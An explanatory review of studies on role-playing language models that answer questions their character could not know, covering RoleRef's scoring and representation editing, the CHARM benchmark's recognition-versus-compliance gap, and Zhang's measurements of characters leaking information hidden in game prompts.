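Liu and colleagues report one average for each kind of question, but they do not specify which of the nine scores go into it. The results for ordinary questions narrow the possibilities. When Gandalf describes meeting Frodo, he has nothing to refuse and no error to correct, so a judge who followed the wording literally would give him 0 on both refusal scales. Even with full marks on the other seven, his average would be

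(2 × 0 + 7 × 2) ÷ 9 = 14 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.56

GPT-4o averaged 1.98 on ordinary questions. Either this average excludes the two refusal scales, or the judge gave credit for correctly not refusing.

On questions that do call for a refusal, those two scales presumably count, but it is unclear whether the other seven do. If all nine count, a reply that misses the conflict completely but is otherwise perfect also scores 1.56. No model in the study averaged that high on false premises or missed events.

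A reply that accepts a false claim should lose points on other scales too. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks Gandalf whether he recommended the Prancing Pony inn to Frodo. He says he did, but in the book Tom Bombadil recommended it. The scores below are illustrative and follow the wording of the scales strictly.

| Scale | Gandalf says he recommended it | Gandalf says it was Tom Bombadil |
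|---|---|---|
| Awareness of false | 0 | 2 |
| Refusal to answer | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 1 | 2 |
| Factual accuracy | 1 | 2 |
| The other five, added together | 10 | 10 |
| Average of all nine | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Average of the two refusal scales | 0 | 1 |

With all nine scales, the wrong reply gets three-quarters as many points as the right one. A perfect correction averages 1 with only two scales, unless the judge counts it as a refusal. An average near 1 on false premises could therefore mean that a model usually corrects the user or that it often accepts the false claim. Separate results for each scale would distinguish these cases.

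### How the models of 2024 did

The study tested 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o as the judge. It used the Gandalf prompt described earlier, which tells the model to refuse questions that go beyond its knowledge or contradict the profile. The final column averages the scores for the five kinds of question with equal weight.

| Model | Ordinary | Another world | Contradicts profile | False premise | Missed event | Average |
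|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3, larger version | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.94 | 1.98 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.24 |

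Every model except Qwen2 7B did well on questions about another world. GPT-4o scored 1.99 on these, close to the maximum, but only 1.38 on questions about events the character had missed. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but they also did worse on questions about missed events.

The prompt already told the models to refuse, so a missing rule can't be the main explanation for the low scores, as it could be in Bai and colleagues' presidents test. But that rule may have been wrong for some questions. A model that follows it by refusing to discuss Goldberry's farewell does worse than one that says Gandalf wasn't there. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, since a correct "no" is not clearly a refusal.

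The tie between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on missed events is odd, because GPT-4o did far better on this kind of question in *TimeChara*. The instruction to refuse may have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more. Or the averages may have hidden a real difference, since a reply that fails *TimeChara*'s pass-or-fail test can still earn points on several of RoleRef's scales.

### Looking for the conflict inside the model

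To find out why some conflicts are harder, Liu and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of four small models to distinguish ordinary questions from those that conflict with the character. They trained each probe on 200 ordinary questions, 200 about another world and 200 with false premises, then tested it on 50 questions of each of the five kinds. They repeated this with six random starting points.

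The probes detected contextual conflicts more accurately than parametric ones, which matches the models' replies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to refuse many questions because they don't detect the conflict. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they miss it. A small model may never have learned who recommended the Prancing Pony, or it may have the fact and not use it while speaking as Gandalf. Ahn and colleagues showed that GPT-4o sometimes failed to use facts it had, since it could place events in the story when asked separately. The probes were also trained without examples of missed events, so the new wording may partly explain their poor results on those questions.

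Liu and colleagues also mapped the models' activity with t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as dots on a flat picture and tries to keep similar lists close together. On the map for Llama 3.1 8B, each character had its own cluster, and characters from the same series were near one another. Questions that concerned another world or contradicted the character's profile were separate from the ordinary ones, in what they call a rejection region. Most questions that had false premises or concerned events the character missed overlapped with the ordinary ones, in a direct response region where the model tends to answer.

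The map may separate questions by subject rather than by whether the model decides to refuse them, despite the names of its regions. Questions about Aunt Petunia and Dudley use different words from questions about Frodo and Weathertop, and would probably lie apart even in a model that answered them all. Questions with false premises use the same names as ordinary questions, so the two would overlap anyway. Comparing questions of the same kind gives better evidence. A model playing Gandalf wrongly accepted the claim about the Prancing Pony but rejected a claim that he had helped the Black Riders cross the Fords of Isen. Liu and colleagues report that the false premises a model catches lie further from the ordinary questions than those it misses, but they illustrate this with only a few examples.

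*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) controls for wording with 213 sets of four questions, closely matched in topic and form. It finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to each type. If role-playing models work the same way, a general push towards refusal could make a model playing Gandalf decline a question, but would not supply the reason Gandalf should give.

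### Pushing the model towards refusal

Liu and colleagues tried to provide such a push with representation editing, which changes a model's internal activity as it processes a question, without changing its weights. They adapted the method from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, h. The method has three steps, which they carry out for each character.

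1. They collect N questions that conflict with the character and N ordinary ones, and record h for each question at every layer. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues explain that the conflicting questions come from other characters, because the model already refuses those reliably, and that they record h at the last token, the final piece of text in the input.

2. They pair the questions and subtract the ordinary activity from the conflicting activity. The average of these differences is the rejection direction, d:

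   Δhᵢ = hᵢ(conflict) − hᵢ(ordinary)

   d = (1/N) Σ Δhᵢ

   Some numbers in the list differ in one way for one pair and in another way for the next, so they probably have little to do with refusing. If the variance σⱼ² of the j-th number is above a limit τ, the method sets that number to zero:

   d′ⱼ = dⱼ if σⱼ² ≤ τ, otherwise 0

3. When a new question arrives, the method measures how closely its activity points in the same direction as d′, using cosine similarity:

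   sim(h, d′) = (h · d′) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖d′‖)

   If the result exceeds a threshold θ, the method adds a multiple of the direction, with λ setting the strength:

   h ← h + λd′

This example uses three numbers, though real lists contain thousands. Suppose two pairs of questions give the differences (3, 1, 5) and (1, 1, −3). Their average is (2, 1, 1), and the variances are 1, 0 and 16. With τ = 2, the third number varies too much to keep, so d′ = (2, 1, 0). A new question with h = (1, 3, 2) has a similarity of about 0.60. If θ and λ are both 0.5, the method changes h to (2, 3.5, 2), and the similarity rises to about 0.75.

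The threshold protects ordinary questions, since the method changes only questions that resemble a conflict, but it also limits what the method can do. Liu and colleagues use the same threshold, θ, to define the two regions. Questions with a similarity of at least θ are in the rejection region, and the rest are in the direct response region. The questions they most want to move are in the direct response region, where the method makes no change. A push at one layer can move a question above the threshold at a later layer, but a question that stays below it at every layer is never changed. The method therefore seems better at strengthening a weak tendency to refuse than at creating one.

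The choice of examples may also limit the direction, because one based on questions about other characters' worlds could partly represent unfamiliar names, which would not help with Goldberry or the Prancing Pony. The direction does seem to transfer between closely related models. Liu and colleagues found that a direction taken from Llama 3.1 8B raised Llama 3 8B's overall average from 1.44 to 1.53, while Llama 3 8B's own direction raised it to 1.52.

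### Editing compared with training

Liu and colleagues compared editing with two ways of training the models on RoleRef's questions and replies. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, about 7 to 8 billion in these models. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains 5 to 7 million additional ones. The researchers hoped LoRA would teach refusal with less risk of over-refusal. The table averages the results for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

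| Method | Ordinary | Another world | Contradicts profile | False premise | Missed event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Representation editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

Editing has the highest average because it harmed ordinary answers least. On the four kinds of conflict alone, the three methods score almost the same, with 1.44 for fine-tuning, 1.46 for LoRA and 1.45 for editing, compared with 1.33 for the prompt. Some of that improvement comes from Qwen2 7B, whose score on questions about another world rose from 1.39 to more than 1.9 with every method. The other three models had little room to improve on those questions.

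Mistral's score on ordinary questions fell the most, from 1.88 to 1.58 with fine-tuning and to 1.61 with LoRA. Liu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary questions each model refused, so the cause is unclear. The most obvious explanation is over-refusal, since a model trained on many refusals may start refusing too much, but duller or less accurate answers would also lower the average.

The best method also depends on the model. LoRA raised Llama 3.1's score on missed events from 0.88 to 1.38, equal to GPT-4o's, and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only 0.05. Llama 3.1's overall average was 1.63 with LoRA and 1.54 with editing. On Mistral, both kinds of training lowered the score on missed events, while editing raised it slightly, from 1.26 to 1.34.

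### Human raters and other judges

GPT-4o wrote the replies used to train the models and also judged the results, so it might have favoured replies that resembled its own. To check this, Liu and colleagues had three other models score Llama 3 8B. They also recruited five readers of novels, who used the same nine scales to score ten examples for each kind of question and each character. The table shows the overall averages.

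| Scored by | Prompt only | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Representation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Human raters | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Qwen-Max | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Every method scored higher than the plain prompt in all five sets of scores, and editing was not clearly better than training in any of them. The largest gap between the three methods in any row is 0.02, which is too small to mean much without a margin of error. False premises and missed events were also the hardest questions according to GPT-4o, the human raters and the three additional judges. This agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's preferences created the pattern. But everyone used the same scales, so the agreement doesn't establish what the averages measure.

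The methods differ more on particular kinds of question. Averaged over the three additional judges, editing left the score for ordinary questions at 1.94, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.91 and LoRA to 1.85. On missed events the order was reversed, with LoRA at 1.16, fine-tuning at 1.10 and editing at 0.98. The human raters' score for missed events stayed at 1.02 with editing and rose to 1.14 with both kinds of training. A developer whose users mostly chat about the character's life would have reason to prefer editing, but training would work better for a game that depends on which characters saw which events.

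Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the character. On MT-Bench, a general conversation test scored out of 10, Mistral got 6.09 after full fine-tuning, 6.91 after LoRA and 7.69 with editing. On the role-play part of the test, it got 6.95, 8.75 and 9.05. Liu and colleagues say editing improves general ability compared with the two kinds of training, but they give no score for the unmodified models, so the gap may consist entirely of harm done by training. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) also found that training newer models on role-play data greatly increased their safety refusals but significantly weakened their general ability to carry out tasks as agents.

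Editing takes little computation, because the developer calculates the direction in advance and the model only has to compare it with each layer's activity and sometimes add it. Liu and colleagues tested editing only on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and they expect larger ones may bring new difficulties. Editing also requires access to a model's internal activity. Developers who use a model through a company's interface lack that access and have to rely on the prompt or on separate checks, like the ones Ahn and colleagues used to locate an event in the story.

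## Recognising a limit and keeping to it, tested with Shakespeare and smartphones

A model playing Shakespeare may describe how he charges his smartphone because it fails to recognise that he never saw one, or it may recognise this and answer anyway. Liu and colleagues blamed most failures to refuse on a lack of recognition. Han and colleagues designed CHARM, released in September 2026, to distinguish the two causes, and found that models more often recognise the limit and answer anyway than fail to recognise it.

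### Two questions about the same thing

A recognition question asks whether the character knows something. A compliance question asks for details about it, as if the character did.

| | Smartphone | Beth Harmon |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition question | Do you know what a smartphone is? | Do you know Beth Harmon? |
| Compliance question | What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies? | Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess? |

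Beth Harmon is the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. A model playing Shakespeare should answer "No" to both recognition questions. Each compliance question has five options, and the correct one is always "I cannot answer that question." For Beth Harmon, the other four are the president of the local chess club, a famous author of chess books, Mr Shaibel the librarian at her orphanage, and Mr Shaibel the custodian there, which is the true answer. The model answers each recognition question and its compliance question in separate conversations, so it can't see its own "No" when it chooses an option.

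CHARM has eight characters from each of five regions: Britain and the United States (counted as one), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are historical, such as Confucius, Don Quixote and the Javanese prince Diponegoro. Each of these 20 gets questions about 30 modern concepts and about the four contemporary characters from the same region. For Shakespeare, these four are Beth Harmon, Emma Watson, Steve Jobs and a girl from the cartoon *Sarah & Duck*. In total, CHARM has 680 recognition questions and 1,332 compliance questions.

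### Four outcomes

Pairing the two answers gives four outcomes, shown here for Shakespeare and Beth Harmon.

| | Declines to say who taught her | Picks a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Says he doesn't know her | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says he knows her | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The table below shows the results for all six models. The last three columns add up to about 100%, because a model that doesn't abstain falls into either the compliance gap or recognition failure.

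| Model | Recognised the limit (%) | Abstained (%) | Compliance gap (%) | Recognition failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 8.9 |

For every model, the compliance gap is larger than the rate of recognition failure. Han and colleagues conclude that models usually recognise the limit and fail to keep to it. GPT-4o is the most striking example, but it is the oldest of the three commercial models, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). GPT‑5.5 dates from April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026) and Gemini from May (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, 2026). Gemini abstained most often, but it is a reasoning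 model, and Han and colleagues let it write up to 2,048 tokens per question, compared with 256 for the others.

Qwen3 has the smallest gap, but that isn't necessarily a good sign. Only cases in which a model recognised the limit can count towards the gap, and Qwen3 recognised it much less often than the other models.

The first two columns also cover different mixes of questions. Modern concepts make up 600 of the 680 recognition questions but only 600 of the 1,332 compliance questions, and the other 732 compliance questions are about people and characters. On those 732 questions, GPT-4o recognised the limit in 588 (80%) and abstained in 76 (10%), so the gap is still very large.

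### Modern concepts and contemporary names

The compliance gap depends heavily on what the question is about.

| Model | Gap for modern concepts (%) | Gap for names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 78.0 |

When GPT-5.5 recognised that Shakespeare wouldn't know what a smartphone was, it almost always had him decline to discuss his, but it almost never did so with Beth Harmon and the other names. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person or character are harder to withhold than general modern concepts.

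They describe the two kinds of question as testing different boundaries, one of time and one of fictional or historical world. But all the names are also contemporary. Emma Watson and Steve Jobs are real people born centuries after Shakespeare died, so his era alone rules them out. The results therefore don't show that another world is a harder boundary than another era.

The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. The smartphone question is about Shakespeare's own habits, so any answer except abstaining implies that he owns a phone. The Beth Harmon question is factual, the true answer is one of the options, and the prompt includes the instruction to "select the correct answer", so GPT-5.5 may have treated it as a quiz. Researchers could test this by swapping the question forms, for example asking Shakespeare when he last played chess with Beth Harmon, or which company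 makes the iPhone.

### Leaks and fabrications

If Shakespeare names a teacher for Beth Harmon, he may be leaking the true answer or choosing a fabrication. A true answer could also be a lucky guess. To check, Han and colleagues had the model play Beth Harmon and asked who taught her to play chess. They count a "parametric override", meaning that the model's own knowledge overrode the role, when three things happen:

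1. As Shakespeare, the model says he doesn't know Beth Harmon.
2. As Shakespeare, it still chooses the custodian.
3. As Beth Harmon, it chooses the custodian again.

The override rate is the share of cases meeting the first two conditions that also meet the third. It was between 78% and 100% for every model except Qwen3. The models also usually answered the same questions correctly when they were given no role. Han and colleagues conclude that many character hallucinations occur because the model fails to suppress knowledge it has.

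The override rate excludes cases where the model chose a false option. The next table compares the true choices with all the gap cases for names. Each model's number of gap cases is its gap rate multiplied by 732, the number of questions.

| Model | Gap cases | Chose the true option | Share of gap cases | Confirmed as overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 407 | 388 | 95% | 388 |
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 81% | 510 |
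| Gemma 3 12B | 390 | 234 | 60% | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 243 | 54% | 212 |
| Qwen3 8B | 220 | 101 | 46% | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 571 | 60 | 11% | 47 |

GPT-4o's override rate is 78% (47 of 60), but those 47 cases are only 8% of its 571 gap cases. In 511 of the 571, it chose an invented option. GPT-5.5 mostly leaked. The explanation that models fail to suppress what they know therefore fits Gemini and GPT-5.5 well, but it accounts for only about half of the cases for Llama and Gemma. It explains very little about GPT-4o, which has the largest overall gap.

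GPT-4o also chose the true option less often than expected by chance. Picking at random from the four options other than abstaining would give the true answer 25% of the time, or about 143 times in 571. GPT-4o chose it 60 times, which suggests that it was avoiding the true answer.

The prompt may be the reason, because it asks for both the correct answer and the one the character "would most likely provide", and these conflict. A model that follows the second instruction might choose whatever a playwright would guess, such as an author of chess books. GPT-4o may have done this while GPT-5.5 followed the first instruction. If so, GPT-4o did treat Shakespeare as knowing nothing about Beth Harmon's life, but had him make something up instead of declining. The models briefly explained each choice before giving it, so anyone with the replies could check whether this happened.

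Leaks and fabrications overlap somewhat, because some of the false options are small edits of the true answer. If a model playing Shakespeare says that Mr Shaibel the librarian taught Beth Harmon, it is wrong about the man's job but right about his name and the orphanage. This answer counts as a false choice, so some of GPT-4o's 511 false choices may be partial leaks.

The kind of error a model makes matters to users. When GPT-5.5's Shakespeare errs, he usually tells them something true that he shouldn't know, whereas GPT-4o's usually misinforms them. The remedies may also differ. An instruction to hold back outside knowledge addresses GPT-5.5's problem, but GPT-4o may already be holding it back, and may instead need explicit permission to decline.

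### Asking about the limit first

Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation. The model first said whether Shakespeare knew Beth Harmon, then answered the question about her chess teacher with its earlier reply still visible. On the 732 questions about names, it abstained 590 times (80.6%), up from 76 (10.4%).

When the recognition and compliance questions were asked in separate conversations, recognising the limit showed no sign of helping GPT-4o keep to it. The model abstained in only 17 of the 588 cases where it had said the character didn't know the name, but in 59 of the 144 where it had said the character did. Each recognition answer covers about nine compliance questions, so the 144 cases come from only about 16 answers, and a few unusual names could produce this pattern. When both questions were asked in the same conversation, the number of abstentions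 was almost exactly the same as the number of cases where GPT-4o had recognised the limit, 588.

The first question may draw the model's attention to the limit, which the model then applies. Or the model, having said "No", may be staying consistent with its own reply. Han and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a similar experiment, gives some support to the first explanation. It uses two-sentence stories in which a person lacks some important information. In one, Mary is in a supermarket, where she picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o correctly said whether people like Mary knew about the problem 95.6% of the time, but it correctly predicted their behaviour, such as whether Mary would pay for the chips or report the mould, only 49.5% of the time. Putting its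 earlier answer about what the person knew in the prompt raised this to 82.8%. The model couldn't have improved by repeating "No", because it had to work out what someone who hadn't seen the mould would do.

General advice helped much less. Instructing GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state left its score at 47.3%, and telling it to think step by step raised the score to 62.8%. Telling the model specifically what the person doesn't know seems to work better than reminding it that people's knowledge differs. Ahn and colleagues' hints about the timeline helped GPT-4o in much the same way.

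There is also good evidence that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn, then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single word, so any change in the second answer had to come from the first. The first answer influenced the second across 22 open-weight models, including two of those in CHARM, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but for some pairs of questions it pushed the second answer in the opposite direction.

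The effect may depend on whether the earlier answer is presented as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with a visible earlier answer if it was the model's own, but not if the prompt attributed it to another model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in moral judgments, large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. If consistency explains GPT-4o's improvement, asking about the limit first may help newer models less.

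A question the character can answer would help separate the explanations. Shakespeare knew the playwright Ben Jonson, so researchers could ask the model playing him whether he knows Jonson, insert a false "No" as its reply, and then ask about Jonson's plays. A model that is only staying consistent with that reply would decline, while one that applies Shakespeare's actual limits should answer.

Asking first could help developers whichever explanation is right, provided that the first answer is correct. A wrong "No" could make a character deny knowing an old friend. CHARM can't measure this risk because all its recognition and compliance questions fall outside the character's knowledge.

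Han and colleagues do have material for such a test. They wrote 736 questions that a character should be able to answer, such as one asking Beth Harmon about her own teacher, and these also include the option to abstain. They use these questions only to confirm what a model knows, but counting how often each character declined to answer them would give a rate of over-refusal.

### How much the multiple-choice format matters

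The instruction is to give what Shakespeare would most likely say, but the correct option is a flat refusal. Tang and colleagues at least include a reason in their refusal option. An option such as "I know of no such lady" would fit the instruction better, and GPT-4o might choose it more often.

The prompt also doesn't include an explanation that abstaining can be correct. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) found that instructions on when to abstain can reduce wrong answers. They removed the right answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models choose a remaining option or abstain. On questions it had consistently answered correctly when the right answer was present, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers, but 9.1% when they included a direction to abstain if no option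 was valid. GPT-4.1 mini's rate on the equivalent questions fell from 41.1% to 27.6%.

A clearer instruction would therefore probably reduce the gaps in CHARM, as stating the rule did for Bai and colleagues' questions about presidents. It might not remove them, since every model Kim and Jung tested still chose some wrong options. CHARM's questions may also be harder to decline because the true answer is still on the list.

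Multiple-choice results may not hold in conversation either. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that multiple-choice scores on two knowledge tests agreed poorly with human grading, and that several models changed rank when they answered in their own words. The ranking of models in CHARM could change in the same way. But the format alone does not explain the gap, since Zhang found a similar one when characters spoke freely.

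Two native reviewers from each region checked the questions and answers. Their agreement was moderate to fairly good, with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.55 for China to 0.79 for South Korea. The reviewers and researchers discussed disagreements and removed questions they couldn't settle, so the final set is probably more reliable than these figures suggest.

### Differences between regions

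The compliance gap was larger for characters from Spain and the English-speaking countries than for those from Indonesia and South Korea. The table averages the six models and shows the lowest and highest result in each region. The override rate covers only questions about names. (Han and colleagues also publish slightly different averages, but these match their results for each model.)

| Region | Average gap (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) | Average override rate (%) |
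|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 56.0 | 29.3 to 90.4 | 78.2 |
| Britain and the United States | 48.6 | 19.7 to 79.5 | 90.8 |
| China | 45.7 | 16.4 to 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Indonesia | 37.9 | 22.6 to 65.7 | 83.2 |
| South Korea | 36.5 | 24.3 to 50.4 | 68.9 |

Han and colleagues suggest that models have learned more about well-documented characters, which makes that knowledge harder to withhold. Models' knowledge also varies by culture. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), models questioned in English did better on American culture than on Spanish or Sundanese culture. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found uneven cultural knowledge across 21 models, and they think uneven training data is a likely cause.

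But uneven knowledge doesn't fully explain the gaps. If it did, the English-speaking region would probably have the largest gap, but Spain does. The averages also include GPT-4o's many false choices, which greater knowledge of a character wouldn't cause. And nearly half of the compliance questions are about the same 30 modern concepts in every region.

Which regions are harder also varies by model. GPT-5.5 had its smallest gap with the English-speaking characters (38.9%), and Qwen3 had its largest with the Korean ones (30.7%). Both results go against the average pattern. The override rates vary even more, partly because some come from very few cases. GPT-4o, for example, chose the true option only 60 times across all five regions.

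With only four historical characters per region, one unusual choice can also affect a result. CHARM classes the boxer Rocky Balboa as historical, and he accounts for a quarter of the English-speaking region's questions about modern concepts. But his film series began in 1976 and follows him into the 2010s, so he could reasonably say he knows what a smartphone is. The Spanish characters are asked about Julián Martínez, a time-travelling agent from a television series, whom Cervantes could conceivably have met. Han and colleagues describe the regional differences as broad tendencies, not fixed properties of the cultures.

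## Information in the prompt that the character could not perceive

When GPT-5.5 had Shakespeare name Beth Harmon's chess teacher, it drew on facts in its weights. In a game, the fact a character shouldn't know is often in the prompt instead. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on game characters and similar agents. In 29 of them, the system gives the model information about the state of the game world. In 37, prompt instructions are used to keep the character in role, and only two papers add a separate safeguard during play.

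In October 2026, Zhang tested whether models keep information that a character could not perceive out of the character's replies. In one example, Gemma-4-31B played a character who overhears two mechanics speaking Spanish. It told a companion that the mechanics were talking about a mirror in the warehouse, when it should have said that it didn't understand them.

### Twin scenes and net use

A character who names the right place may have guessed. To measure guessing, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact, an object and its location. In one scene, Alex says the glove is in the church in version A and the broom is in the stairwell in version B. In both versions, the character can't hear him and a companion asks the same question.

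A reply uses the "target" if it names the object or place from its own version, and the "foil" if it names one from the other version. Net use is the difference:

D = I(target) − I(foil)

Each I is 1 if the reply names that fact and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang averages D over all replies and reports it in percentage points.

| What the character does | D in version A | D in version B | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
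| Names the church in A and the stairwell in B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 |
| Guesses the church both times | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Says both times that they didn't hear | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model gives 20 replies, ten to each version. If 12 mention the fact from their own scene and two mention the fact from its twin, net use is (12 − 2) ÷ 20, or 50 percentage points. Counting correct mentions alone would give 60%, including some lucky guesses. The subtraction removes guesses only on average, so you can't tell from net use which of the 12 replies were guesses.

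A fabricated answer can also score zero. A character who claims that Alex mentioned a rope in the attic names neither fact, so it gets the same score as one who admits to hearing nothing. Low net use therefore means that the character did not reveal the hidden fact, but it may still have made something up instead of declining.

A model could also reach a net use of 0 by having every character claim to have heard nothing. Zhang therefore made the same speech accessible to the character in matching scenes, for example by marking it as audible or giving the character a working translator. Permitted use is the share of replies in these scenes that name the target. An ideal model has a net use of 0 and a permitted use of 100%.

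A program scores the replies by searching them for 12 objects and 12 places, along with their synonyms. Its judgment of whether a reply used the target matched the human label in 773 of 782 cases. In separate conversations, Zhang also asked each model to translate the foreign speech and to say, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand it.

### Leaks from models that stated the limit correctly

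The first study used three characters from a role-playing game and 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The speech was either in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the characters don't speak, or in English that they couldn't hear. Net use averaged 66.7 points for speech the characters couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech they couldn't hear, and no model scored below 45 on either. Asked about speech that the prompt marked as inaudible, one character reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target.

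When asked directly about the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models correctly said in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand it. In the scenes where models got this right, net use was still 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall average. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, said every time that the character understood. Two other models often misread the note that the character couldn't hear. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a limit and keeping to it. Gu and colleagues found that even GPT-5 was at least 30 percentage points worse at predicting what an uninformed person would do than at saying what that person knew.

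Sometimes a character denies knowing something and reveals it in the same reply. One character says, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." This counts as a leak under net use because the reply names the place.

Models used the hidden fact even when the companion didn't ask for it. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what was said, and 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, which a plain "no" would have answered.

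The wording of the limit also made a large difference, as these averages for the 11 models show. A flag here is a short label attached to the speech in the scene record.

| Limit | How the prompt expresses it | Net use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot understand | List of languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| Cannot understand | Flag that the character did not understand | 45.1 |
| Cannot understand | List, plus a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language | 34.0 |
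| Cannot hear | Flag that the speech was inaudible | 72.2 |
| Cannot hear | Inaudibility narrated in the scene | 46.4 |

When the prompt flags both limits, role-playing models leak speech the character could not hear more than speech in a language the character does not understand. The reverse is true when the scene says that the character cannot hear the speech, but the prompt only lists the languages the character knows. A claim that one kind of limit is harder for models than another therefore means little unless the prompt states both in the same way.

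### Hidden actions, private messages and choices

In the second study, Zhang used a shorter prompt with one event and a label stating whether the character had access to it. In 96 scenes with invented characters, net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages to someone else, 60.6 for actions out of sight and 35.6 for speech in a foreign language.

The hidden fact also affected what characters did. Four models had to choose between two places to search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact to point to one place instead of the other, characters chose that place 49 to 63 percentage points more often. A game that checked only dialogue would miss this kind of leak, for example when a guard says he heard nothing but might still walk straight to the player's hiding place.

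Knowledge in a model's weights can likewise affect a character's answers without being stated. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents. They paired obscure real products and organisations with invented counterparts, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb", and the prompt told the respondent that they had never heard of the item. In 96 questions to each of two models, no respondent claimed to know a real item. Yet five models rated real items with favourable reputations 0.32 points higher than their counterparts on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this difference may come from how the names look, since the matching was imperfect.

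For items with unfavourable reputations, the average difference was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. Respondents rated real household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins and real brands 0.63 points above theirs. Net use avoids this problem because it counts named facts, but it can't detect influence that doesn't appear in the character's words.

### Proprietary models

Zhang asked six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, only the question about what was said. For comparison with the table, the 11 smaller models averaged 82 points on that question for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech.

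| Model | Foreign speech, languages listed | Foreign speech, flag | Unheard speech, flag | Permitted use (%) |
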